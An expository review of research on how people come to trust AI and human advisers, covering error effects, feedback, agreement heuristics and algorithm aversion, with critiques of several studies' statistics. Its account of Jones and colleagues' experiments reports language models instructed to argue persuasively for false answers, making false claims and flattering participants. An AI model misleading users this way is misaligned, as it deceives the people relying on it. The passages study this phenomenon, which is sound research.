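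The same problem affects a result from a 2019 study by Yu and colleagues, reported in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025). Over a series of trials, people's trust tended to rise if the system was right at least 70% of the time and to fall if it was less accurate. People would show this turning point if they began by expecting 70% accuracy and gave successes and errors equal weight, or if they began by expecting 50% and gave an error 2.3 times the weight of a success. The turning point is evidence of a bias only if the experimenter knows what people expected at the start. Expectations can differ between tasks, and the game-show participants expected 60%.

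### How many errors, and on which tasks

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how an AI tool's errors affect what people will pay to use it. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written description, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The computer picked a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this procedure, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them.

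The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The counting rule $(s+1)/(n+2)$ gives success rates of 83%, 67% and 50% for these records, so a participant who cared only about the average payoff should have bid about 42, 33 and 25 cents.

| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that the record alone would justify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27 cents | 42 cents |
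| 3 | 24 cents | 33 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Participants may have bid less than the record justified because they had to write the descriptions themselves and doubted that they could do it well, or because they disliked gambling. But four extra errors lowered their bids by only 6 cents, when the record justified a drop of about 17 cents. On this measure they reacted too little to errors, and they undervalued the most reliable tool the most. Since every participant saw at least one error, the experiment can't show how much the first error lowered bids.

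In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, average bids were 23 cents after the AI made errors on the simplest diagrams and 25 cents after it made errors on the most complex ones, a difference that could well be due to chance ($p = 0.16$). The researchers had expected errors on easy tasks to do more damage. AI systems sometimes fail at things people find simple and succeed at things people find hard, a pattern researchers call the "jagged frontier", and earlier studies had found that people judged a system less accurate if it failed on an easy task. In this experiment, easy-task errors did lower participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them slightly more than hard-task errors did.

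Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate odd errors if they can see the pattern. For example, if a tool fails only on simple diagrams, users can predict its errors and draw those diagrams by hand. Errors with no visible pattern might deter people more, but this experiment did not include any.

### Explanations and recovery

*The Relationship Between Performance and Trust in AI in E-Finance* (Maier, Menold and McComb, 2022) describes a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who had seen an automated aid make an error came to distrust even reliable aids, unless they were told why the error happened.

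People may react so sharply because they expect machines to be perfect, and so take any error as a sign that the whole system is faulty. Psychologists call this expectation the "perfect automation schema". Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, used it to predict the effect of a single piece of bad investment advice. In their experiment, 294 South Korean adults who had invested in funds made three rounds of hypothetical decisions. Two thirds of the participants received bad advice in the second round and saw the resulting loss. Half of these then read an explanation, which cited causes such as a decline in biotech shares and recommended diversification. About half of all participants had a human adviser instead of an AI, and the figures below combine the two groups.

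The error reduced trust by about 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, compared with continued good advice. Han and Ko describe this as a disproportionate shock (partial η² = 0.141, which leaves out variation due to other factors), but they had no standard for how large a proportionate drop would be. A user who has seen one good recommendation and one bad one has seen the adviser fail half the time, so she should revise her opinion a good deal.

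The shock also barely outlasted the next round:

| Group | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good advice throughout | 4.60 | 4.88 | +0.28 |
| Error, then explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 | +0.25 |
| Error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 | +0.18 |

After the error, one more round of good advice restored nearly all the lost trust, even without an explanation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an error lowers trust much more than a success raises it. It is fairly consistent with the version of the simple model that weights errors and successes equally, because average trust began not far above the middle of the scale, where gains and losses should be similar.

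Han and Ko nevertheless conclude that explanations helped to repair trust, because the two groups that saw an error differed significantly in how their trust changed over the three rounds. Their trust was almost equal in rounds 1 and 3, so the difference must come mainly from round 2. According to the paper's description of the procedure, participants received the explanation only after round 2, so it couldn't have caused a difference in that round. The result is therefore weak evidence that the explanation had any effect. The decisions were also hypothetical, and Han and Ko measured what people said about trusting and using the adviser rather than whether they followed its advice.

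An explanation of an error ought to restore trust only if it changes what the user should expect from future advice. If a saver learns that her adviser relied on an out-of-date interest rate and that the company has since corrected it, the error is weaker evidence about the adviser's future advice. If she learns only that markets fell, she still doesn't know whether a better adviser would have predicted the fall.

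### Early and late errors

When the cases are alike and the user has counted all of them, the order of successes and errors should not affect her final estimate. Nine successes and one error give 10/12, or 0.83, whether the error came first or last. But an early error leaves her with a much lower estimate at the time. Her estimate is 1/3 after an error on the first recommendation, compared with 0.83 after nine successes and then an error. If she gives up on the adviser after that first error, she never sees the nine successes that would have raised her estimate.

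The simple model of trust predicts the opposite for a user who keeps using the adviser, with late errors reducing trust more than early ones. If trust starts at 0.8 and both fractions are 0.1, an error followed by nine successes leaves trust at 0.89, while nine successes followed by an error leave it at 0.83. This happens because each new outcome has the same influence in the model, and the influence of older outcomes fades.

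Little evidence shows which description is right. Rechkemmer and Yin cite research on investors who received several pieces of information about a stock's performance and relied heavily on the most recent, which suggests that late errors might matter more. In a 30-turn investment simulation by Maier and colleagues, however, the share of participants who changed how much money they gave to an AI fell by about 0.6 percentage points per turn, or roughly 17 points in total. If opinions become more fixed in this way, early errors matter more.

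Han and Ko always placed the error in the second of three rounds, so they could not test whether its timing mattered. Anthis and colleagues showed some participants the diagrams from easiest to hardest and others from hardest to easiest, so errors on easy tasks came early for some and late for others. This design could be used to study timing, but their hypotheses concerned only the number of errors and the difficulty of the tasks. There is not yet a good basis for saying whether early or late errors do more lasting harm to trust in an AI adviser.

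### Comparing the adviser with oneself

An error should matter less to a user who would have done worse alone. Maier and colleagues looked for signs that users compare the AI's results with their own. In their simulation, 45 people started with $5 and on each turn divided their money between four fictional stocks and an AI that invested in the same stocks. After each turn, they saw their own return and the AI's. Maier and colleagues treat the share of money given to the AI as a measure of trust, although it measures reliance.

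Participants changed the AI's share of the money on about one turn in three. On those turns, the gap between the AI's return and the participant's own explained 13.6% of the variation in how much they changed it, compared with 5.4% for the AI's return alone and 2.3% for the participant's alone. The size of the gap mattered as well as its direction. For every ten percentage points the gap moved in the AI's favour, the change in the AI's share was on average 11.5 points more favourable to it. When Maier and colleagues included turns with no change, the gap explained only 3.7% of the variation.

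Even this result is doubtful because of how the AI was programmed. The probability that the AI did worse than the participant equalled the share of money the participant had given it. Someone who gave it 90% would therefore usually see it do worse, and would probably give it less next time anyway, since there was little room to give more. Someone who gave it 10% would usually see it do better and, with little room to give less, would probably give more next time. So people who picked their shares at random would have seemed to respond to the gap.

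Yin and colleagues provide better support. In an exploratory analysis of their first two experiments, they found signs that participants compared the model's score with their own and trusted the model more if it had outscored them, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

This is a sensible comparison, but Yin and colleagues had shown participants their own scores, while users in everyday life often have to guess theirs. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, participants with the 60% adviser were on average about 60% confident in their own guesses, but only 37% of those guesses were right. The adviser seemed no better than they were, so they had no reason to defer to it. If they had always taken its answer, they would have been right 60% of the time, but they were right only 46% of the time when they knew its score and 48% when they didn't.

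### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Much of the concern about AI advisers is that people will follow bad advice, but users can also lose by ignoring good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared these two errors among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The public sample came from a 2022 survey in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

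Kahn and colleagues report that, in the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and rejected right advice in 44.4%. The figures for the public were 9.0% and 45.1%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

However, the rejection figures are probably much too high. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, with AI advice in about 44% of them, which would give about 520 trials with AI advice, and the analysis contains 516. The numbers for the public match too. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who was already right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having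 rejected right advice. The experimenters also chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it should have been. A rejection rate of 44.4% of all trials would then mean that cadets turned down nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations.

The difference in how often the groups followed wrong advice is more credible. Kahn and colleagues estimate that, on trials with wrong advice, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, background in AI and skill at the task. They think West Point's training may explain this difference. However, the cadets took part three years later than the public and chose to attend a military academy, so the groups could also differ in other ways.

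The cadets also paid more attention than the public to the adviser's record, which was given only as a description in words. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser, human or AI, had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6% when it was still undergoing testing. The description made almost no difference to the public, who changed their answers in 11.7% and 11.4% of trials respectively. Yet the public had more to gain from knowing which advisers were well tested, because they had identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly in practice, little better than guessing, compared with 77% for the cadets.

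## Can users judge reliability when nobody tells them which advice was right?

Most of the participants who had to judge an adviser's errors had someone to tell them what the errors were. Outside experiments, users often have nobody. A saver may wait 20 years to find out whether her adviser was right about her pension, and someone who asks a chatbot how to patch up a quarrel may never find out. They have to judge the adviser from its advice, its arguments and what they already know. Jones and colleagues tested how well people can do this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

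### Five conversations with an adviser

In the first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. Every question had two possible answers, and the students got 49% right, no better than guessing. Each student then discussed five of the questions by text message with "an advisor", which was in fact OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, asked it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false claims. They warned the students that the adviser might not always be correct.

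The adviser built its record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer in all four, in two or in none, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the student answered again and then learned the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the student on a question the student had been unsure about. Students switched to its answer 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had never been right. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure the students were.

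The counting rule $(s+1)/(n+2)$ gives these three advisers an 83%, 50% and 17% chance of being right the next time. Students who had seen four successes were therefore sensible to switch. Those who had seen two had little reason to switch, and those who had seen none had good reason not to, unless the arguments themselves were good evidence. But the arguments were a poor guide to the right answer. In the fifth conversation, the adviser persuaded students of false answers 82% of the time and of true ones 76%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

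The students learned to discount the worst adviser's recommendations but not to do the opposite, even though there were only two possible answers. If they had done the opposite, they would have become surer of their own answers when the adviser disagreed with them. Instead, their confidence moved an average of 19 points towards its answer, on a scale where 100 points is a swing from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other.

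The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who never learned the correct answers. They switched 90%, 88% and 89% of the time, so the record made no detectable difference. But a difference would be hard to detect when students switch this often.

The third experiment made switching much harder. The final question was now the one that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have an adviser that was always right or never right in the first four rounds. Half the students had no conversations and saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" naming one answer as correct.

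| Final question | Adviser's record | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure, conversation | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| | Never right | 61% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| | Never right | 21% | 48% |
| Sure and correct, hint only | Always right | 25% | 19% |
| | Never right | 6% | 16% |

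When students were told which advice was right, the adviser's record strongly affected how often they followed it. Without that feedback, they followed the adviser that was never right slightly more often than the one that was always right, though the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.35$). Nearly half of the students who had just heard four false arguments were persuaded by a fifth to abandon a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

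### What the students learned from feedback

The adviser's record affected how often students followed its advice even when the advice was a one-line hint. Nobody builds rapport with a one-line message, so rapport built up over four conversations is a less likely explanation for why students followed the always-right adviser. Jones and colleagues suggest that students treated the adviser as a *cue*, much as someone might learn that a particular barometer is usually right about rain. On this account, conversation and a good record each make advice more persuasive, independently of the other.

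The evidence for two separate effects depends on how the difference is measured. Replacing a hopeless record with a perfect one raised switching by 46 percentage points in conversation but only 19 points with hints. Jones and colleagues tested the difference using odds. The perfect record multiplied the odds of switching by about eight in conversation and about five with hints, and these effects did not differ significantly. When they measured the change in confidence instead, the record had a larger effect in conversation, but the difference was only just significant ($p = 0.049$). Students can clearly learn an adviser's record from bare hints, but a good record may still have more influence in conversation.

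Jones and colleagues also conclude that reliance on AI advisers starts high and is lost rather than gained. Reliance did start high, but when it had room to rise, successes changed it as much as errors did. In the first two experiments, students without feedback followed the adviser about 89% of the time, which left little room for an increase. Those who had seen it succeed four times followed it only slightly more often, while those who had seen it fail four times followed it 61% of the time. In the third experiment, students who had conversations without feedback switched about 44% of the time. Four successes raised that to 67% and four errors lowered it to 21%, a change of 23 points each way.

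In an older study of human advice, *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) report that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

### Mistaken or misleading?

At the end of the first experiment, students rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were honest mistakes, and how likely it was that someone had instructed it to mislead. For the adviser that was never right, the average rating was 5.7 out of 7 for honest mistakes and 5.9 for instructions to mislead. The students knew it was unreliable but could not say why, and Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice.

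Feedback showed the students that an answer was wrong but not how the adviser had come to give it, so they had little evidence of why it was wrong. An adviser that guessed would be wrong four times in a row only once in 16, so four errors are some evidence of an intent to mislead. But an honest adviser with a basic misconception about physics could have the same record. A user who puts the errors down to ignorance of physics might still trust the adviser on tax, while one who suspects an intent to mislead has reason to doubt it on every subject.

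The design also limits how far these results apply to ordinary chatbots. The students came from one American university, had five short conversations in a single session and received no reward for correct answers. The model was instructed to win the argument, whereas a chatbot that makes an unintended mistake may defend it less skilfully or back down when the user objects.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

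Other researchers have found that people can tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments, participants estimated the dates of historical events and received an adviser's estimate with a range around it. Someone who knows only that the French Revolution happened in the late 1700s can tell that an adviser who says 1650 is a poor one. A very wide range also suggests that the adviser doesn't know. People have much less to judge by when the adviser chooses between two answers, because a poor adviser's wrong answer looks no more absurd than a good adviser's.

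Even with two options, though, a user can count how often the adviser agrees with her. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, show when this works. If the user is right with probability $a$, the adviser is right with probability $b$ and their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement rate} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

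A saver who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%. Agreement is therefore evidence of accuracy, but a 20-point gap in accuracy produces only an 8-point gap in agreement. If she mistakes the agreement rate for the accuracy rate, she will underrate both advisers. If she is only guessing, she will agree with every adviser half the time and learn nothing about their accuracy.

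She can do better by taking her confidence into account. Suppose, as before, that she is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 50% on the rest. On the questions she knows well, she will agree with the better adviser 74% of the time and with the worse one 58%. On the others she will agree with both half the time, so those questions should not affect her opinion of either. She can count an adviser as right when it agrees with her and wrong when it disagrees, to the degree that she is sure of her own answer. Pescetelli and Yeung call this the *agreement-in-confidence* heuristic.

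They tested whether people learn this way by flashing two boxes of dots on a screen and asking participants which contained more. They adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. In the first experiment, 46 people received advice from four virtual advisers, each shown with a photograph of a face. Two advisers were right on 80% of trials and two on 60%, and their errors were independent of the participant's. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no such feedback.

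The more accurate advisers had more influence in both the group with feedback and the group without it, measured by how far participants' confidence shifted after the advice. Feedback made no detectable difference, although with 23 people in each group the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Participants without feedback also rated the more accurate advisers as more competent, but not significantly so ($p = 0.07$).

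Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found a similar habit in people using a machine-learning model. When people had no information about the model's performance, they based their reliance on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt sure. This effect changed once they saw the model's overall performance. It also depended on how confident they were when they and the model disagreed, which makes sense if a disagreement counts against the model only when the user has good reason to think she is right.

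### Advisers who share the user's mistakes

Agreement stops being good evidence of reliability when the user and the adviser tend to make the same mistakes. The saver and her 80% accurate adviser agree on 62% of questions if their errors are independent, but on 90% if the adviser errs only when she does. The adviser is equally accurate in both cases, but it looks far better to her in the second. An adviser that only repeated her opinions would always agree with her but give her no new information.

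Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment varied how accurate advisers were separately from how often they agreed with participants. One adviser was right 60% of the time but agreed with participants on 80% of trials, because it agreed with five out of six of their mistakes. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed on 60% of trials, because it agreed with one mistake in six. Participants without feedback rated the advisers that agreed with them more often as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings. Accuracy had a small effect on how far they followed the advice, but agreement had a larger one.

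The agreement-in-confidence heuristic predicts this small effect. People are more often right when they feel sure, so an accurate adviser agrees with them more on those trials than an inaccurate one does, even if its overall agreement rate is no higher. Feedback made accuracy matter much more, but participants who heard the tone still rated an adviser that often agreed with them above an equally accurate one that disagreed more often.

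A third experiment used three advisers that were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. One tended to agree when participants were right and confident, another when they were right but unsure, and the third was neutral. The second is more useful because it is most accurate when the user needs help. Participants who received feedback rated it the most competent of the three. Without feedback, participants gave the highest ratings to the adviser that agreed with their confident answers. Its lead over the neutral adviser was clear, but its lead over the more useful one could have been due to chance. The more useful adviser was rated no lower than the neutral one, although the heuristic predicts that it should have come last.

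These habits can reinforce one another in a group. Pescetelli and Yeung ran computer simulations of many judges who advised each other without feedback. The judges came to trust those who shared their initial bias, and the biases persisted when judges also chose whom to consult based on trust.

### Why agreement did not help in the conversations

Jones and colleagues had expected students to pick up some signs of reliability without feedback, but their second and third experiments showed no effect of any such signs on the final question. One reason is that they deliberately made agreement uninformative. Each student discussed questions they had answered confidently, some correctly and some wrongly, and the adviser agreed with their first answer on exactly two of the first four. The always-right adviser agreed with the student's correct answers and the never-right adviser agreed with the student's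 mistakes, but a student without feedback could see only that the adviser had agreed twice and disagreed twice, on questions where the student felt sure each time.

Someone who applied the agreement-in-confidence heuristic perfectly would therefore have rated them about equally. The students also had only four conversations to learn from, while participants in Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment met each adviser 100 times. The two sets of results are compatible, since people can learn from agreement when it is informative, and the conversations show how they behave when it isn't.

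Everyday use may often be closer to the conversations. People tend to ask an AI adviser about things they don't know, and a user who would otherwise guess learns nothing from its agreement. Her confidence may not help either, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments by Jones and colleagues were wrong. The questions were unusually deceptive, but someone with a common misconception about investing is in the same position, and an adviser that corrects her will seem worse than one that repeats it.

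The students had one other source of evidence, the arguments themselves. The model made false statements in 94% of conversations when it argued for a false answer, compared with 7% when it argued for a true one. Whether people could use this evidence depended on how confident they were at the start. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations from all their experiments and estimated that true arguments had an advantage of about 17 percentage points over false ones among participants who were 90% confident, but only about one point among those who were 50% confident. Almost all of this advantage came from participants who were confident and correct, who were harder to talk out of their answers.

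In the third experiment, students without feedback accepted 81% of the true arguments and 48% of the false ones when the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations. With hints, they accepted 25% of the true answers and 32% of the false ones, so the discussion apparently helped them spot falsehoods. They rated the never-right conversational adviser as more deceptive than the always-right one, but followed it no less often on the final question.

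Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Each time they rejected an argument, nobody settled the disagreement. They may instead have thought less of the adviser but found its last argument good enough to persuade them anyway.

### Fluency and apparent confidence

Conversations persuaded students far more often than hints did (42% of the time compared with 17% in the third experiment). A fluent explanation can be evidence that an answer is right, because someone who understands a subject can usually explain it. But a language model can argue fluently for either answer, so its fluency alone is weak evidence. Flattery is even weaker evidence, yet in the pooled conversations, the odds that a participant switched were about 2.5 times as high when the model's first message flattered them, after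 allowing for how they had opened the conversation. This is only a correlation, since the researchers did not vary flattery at random.

Participants who said they enjoyed thinking hard about problems were slightly harder to persuade, but those who described themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were not.

Users may also go by how confident the adviser seems, which can be sensible. In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, half of the advisers were always right when they said they were sure. Even without feedback, participants gave these advisers more weight than equally accurate ones whose expressed confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

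Many AI systems don't display their confidence, so users have to infer it. Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, showed people a series of decisions about which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern, and asked them to rate how confident the decision-maker seemed. The decision-maker was labelled "robot" or "other person", but the same statistical model generated the decisions in both cases. On average, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46. They gave higher ratings to faster answers, and speed affected their ratings of the robot more. Inferring a machine's confidence from its speed is doubtful, because its speed may depend on its hardware rather than on the difficulty of the question.

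The gap between machines and people also appeared when the machine was described as a "computer algorithm" and when the questions were about countries' populations. It disappeared overall when the task was to name the emotion on a face. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people see machines as more confident on tasks where they expect them to be more accurate, and tested this with two algorithms. Participants first watched one algorithm get 79% of its answers right and the other 54%, with feedback. Both then got 65% right, and participants received no feedback. Participants still rated the algorithm that had been more accurate as more confident, at 59 versus 55.

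A user can therefore count the same belief twice. If the saver expects her adviser to be accurate, its recommendations may seem confident to her, and she may take that confidence as a further reason to think they are accurate, even though the adviser has given her no new evidence. In another experiment, Colombatto and Fleming found that people changed their answers more often on an algorithm's advice than on a person's, although both were equally accurate. They didn't measure perceived confidence there, so they can't say whether it caused the difference.

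### Questions with no correct answer

Users will never get feedback on some questions. If a user asks whether to take a promotion or spend more time with her children, nobody can tell her afterwards which advice was correct. One might therefore expect her to prefer an adviser that agrees with her.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested this with 121 British and American adults. Participants first completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One adviser recommended the option the participant's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values. The second recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared about less. The third appealed to the participant's own values but recommended the opposite option. For example, it might tell a parent who puts family first to accept a promotion because the extra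 money would help the children.

When asked which adviser they would consult, participants chose the one that matched only their reasons 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the one that matched both their decision and their reasons and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. They may have wanted to hear the other side from an adviser that shared their priorities. However, the researchers inferred each participant's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it. Someone who values family may still have wanted the promotion, in which case the adviser that supposedly disagreed with them was recommending the decision they wanted.

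The preference also weakened when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what they would say. The adviser that matched both decision and reasons gained about 13 percentage points on the one that matched only the reasons, and no adviser was reliably ahead. Unlike in the first part of the study, participants could also turn down all three advisers. They did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% when the adviser would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

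## Do an AI and a human with the same record get the same trust?

Suppose the saver also consults a human adviser, who has likewise picked the better plan in 18 of his last 20 recommendations. If she began with no opinion of either adviser, she should now give each an 86% chance of being right next time. But she may have expected more of one than of the other. Say she expected software to be right 95% of the time and people 75%, and held each belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten cases. Using the formula that combines an expectation with a record, her estimates should now be:

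$$\frac{9.5+18}{10+20} \approx 0.92 \quad \text{(software)} \qquad\qquad \frac{7.5+18}{10+20} = 0.85 \quad \text{(person)}$$

The identical records have cut the gap between her estimates from 20 percentage points to about 7. After 200 recommendations with the same success rate, the gap should be about one point. So a user who treats a machine and a person differently after a short record isn't necessarily biased, but the difference should shrink as the record grows.

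Ideally, an experiment would show people the same record and the same advice, and change only whether the adviser is labelled an AI or a human. Most research on algorithm aversion (giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine) and algorithm appreciation (giving it more) has changed something else as well.

### Aversion and appreciation

The term "algorithm aversion" became popular through a 2015 paper of that name by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In their five experiments, participants saw forecasts made by an algorithm, a human, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's. In most of the experiments, the human forecasts were the participant's own. People who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had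 also seen it beat the human.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite pattern. Their participants made estimates about a picture, the popularity of songs and people's romantic attraction to each other, then received advice and could revise their answers. They gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from people. Other researchers asked to predict the result had expected the reverse.

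These findings can both be true. Logg and colleagues' participants knew nothing about how the algorithm had performed, while many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had watched an algorithm make errors. People may start out expecting more of algorithms than of other people, then change their minds when they see an algorithm make mistakes.

The studies also compared the algorithm with different alternatives. Dietvorst and colleagues mostly asked people to choose between an algorithm and their own judgement, which people often overrate, as the game-show participants did. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with other people, and found that appreciation of the algorithm weakened when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professional forecasters also relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

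How researchers measure reliance also matters. Suppose someone would give an algorithm's estimate 45% of the weight and her own 55%. If she can move partway towards the advice, she shows considerable reliance on it. If she has to choose one estimate or the other, she picks her own and seems to reject the algorithm completely.

Neither set of experiments shows whether people trust a machine and a person equally when the two have the same record. In the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the algorithm was better than the human, so people who avoided it chose the worse forecaster. The advisers in Logg and colleagues' experiments had no visible record.

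Errors don't always turn people against machines either. Logg and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Dijkstra and colleagues in which people agreed more with the same argument about a logic problem when it came from an "expert system" than from a human. In a 1999 study by Dijkstra, people kept this preference after seeing the system make a mistake.

### Expecting machines to be perfect

A common explanation for algorithm aversion is the perfect automation schema. Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), in a review of trust in people and in automation, argued that people expect machines to be nearly perfect but expect other people to make mistakes. A machine's error is therefore more surprising and damages trust more.

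This explains why trust in a machine might fall further, but not why it would end up lower than trust in a person with the same record. In the saver's calculation, her estimate fell from 95% to 92% for the software and rose from 75% to 85% for the person, but it was still higher for the software. If she holds both expectations equally firmly, her estimate will always remain higher for the adviser she expected more of, as long as their records are equal.

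For the machine to fall behind, its errors have to mean something different to her. Suppose she thinks that software either works, in which case it is right 99% of the time, or is faulty, in which case it is right 50% of the time. She starts out 90% sure that it works, and so gives its first recommendation a 94% chance of being right. Then it makes an error. Working software would rarely do that, so the probability that it works falls to

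$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.15$$

and the chance that its next recommendation is right falls to 57%. If she expected a human adviser to be right 80% of the time, and held that belief as firmly as if she had seen ten cases, one error would lower her estimate only to 73%. She now has reason to prefer the person, although each adviser has made one recommendation and got it wrong.

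This way of thinking makes some sense, since a program with a bug may keep making the same mistake. But it also implies that her trust should recover quickly. If the software's next five recommendations turn out well, her estimate should climb back to 91%. The investors in Han and Ko's study did regain nearly all their trust after one more round of good advice. Her trust stays low only if she stops using the software or never learns that its later advice was right.

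The explanation also depends on people expecting near perfection. Madhavan and Wiegmann were writing about automated aids, long before people had experience of chatbots that make things up. The game-show participants expected GPT-4 to get only about three out of five answers right, so its errors could hardly have shocked them.

### A good record in conversation

Jones and colleagues compared a language model directly with human advisers in the fourth experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* The procedure was much the same as in their first experiment, with feedback after every conversation, but they recruited American adults online, used OpenAI's newer model GPT-5, and had some participants advise others. They told both the human advisers and the model which answer to argue for.

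The adviser argued for the right answer in either all or half of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, on a question the participant had answered with about 90% confidence. The table shows how often the 263 participants who received advice switched to the adviser's answer.

| Adviser | Right half the time | Always right | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
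| Language model | 55% | 90% | 35 points |
| Human | 45% | 51% | 6 points |

A perfect record made the model far more persuasive but had no detectable effect on how persuasive human advisers were. The two effects differed significantly ($p = 0.002$), but the estimate for human advisers is imprecise. With 123 participants, a rough calculation suggests the true effect of a perfect record could be anywhere from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 24.

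The counting rule gives the same estimate for the AI and the human, so on the record alone, people should have treated them alike. Participants had also learned that they had got two of the first four questions wrong, despite feeling sure of all four answers. The experimenters had deliberately picked two questions that each participant had got right and two that they had got wrong. Someone who considered both the adviser's record and their own would have switched after four successes, whether the adviser was a model or a person.

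The model was also more persuasive than the human before either had a record. In the first conversation, participants who disagreed with the adviser switched to the model's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time. Jones and colleagues take these figures as further evidence that trust in language models is lost rather than gained. But the advisers were mostly arguing for true answers in those first conversations, which are easier to defend. Among advisers that were right half the time, the model's initial success rate was 74%. Compared with that baseline, a perfect record appears to have raised the model's success rate by 16 points, and a mixed record to have lowered it by 19. This analysis was exploratory, and the rise was less certain when Jones and colleagues used a different baseline.

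### What the model wrote

Although the advisers had equal records, their advice differed. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' (a median of 237 characters compared with 56). The model used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, and human advisers did in 13%. Even when arguing for the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. For example, one human adviser defended a correct answer by claiming that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

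Human advisers often didn't know the answers. They had taken the same quiz as everyone else, and the experimenters made them argue against their own answer about half the time. They gave up their assigned position in 6% of conversations, while the model never did in 702. A participant who hears a muddled explanation and then learns that the human adviser was right may reasonably attribute it to luck. Participants had noticed both records, since they estimated that always-right models and always-right people had said incorrect things at similar rates. But a perfect record raised the adviser's reliability rating only for the model, from 4.3 to 5.4 out of 7.

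Participants' beliefs about machines probably can't explain the result. The screen called every adviser "an advisor", and participants guessed at the end whether they had been talking to an AI. Of those who had talked to the model, 94% guessed correctly, but 53% of those who had talked to a person also thought it was an AI. If people gave records more credit because they believed the adviser was a machine, participants who mistook a person for an AI should have been easier to persuade than those who didn't, but the two groups were about equally likely to be persuaded. The experiment therefore shows that a model benefits more from a good record than an untrained person arguing for an assigned answer does. It doesn't show that people give machines more credit than a knowledgeable human who argued equally well.

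Jones and colleagues also suggest that people may see a model as more consistent than a person, and so treat its past as a better guide to its future. That would be a sensible reason to give a model's record more weight, but this experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the quality of the arguments.

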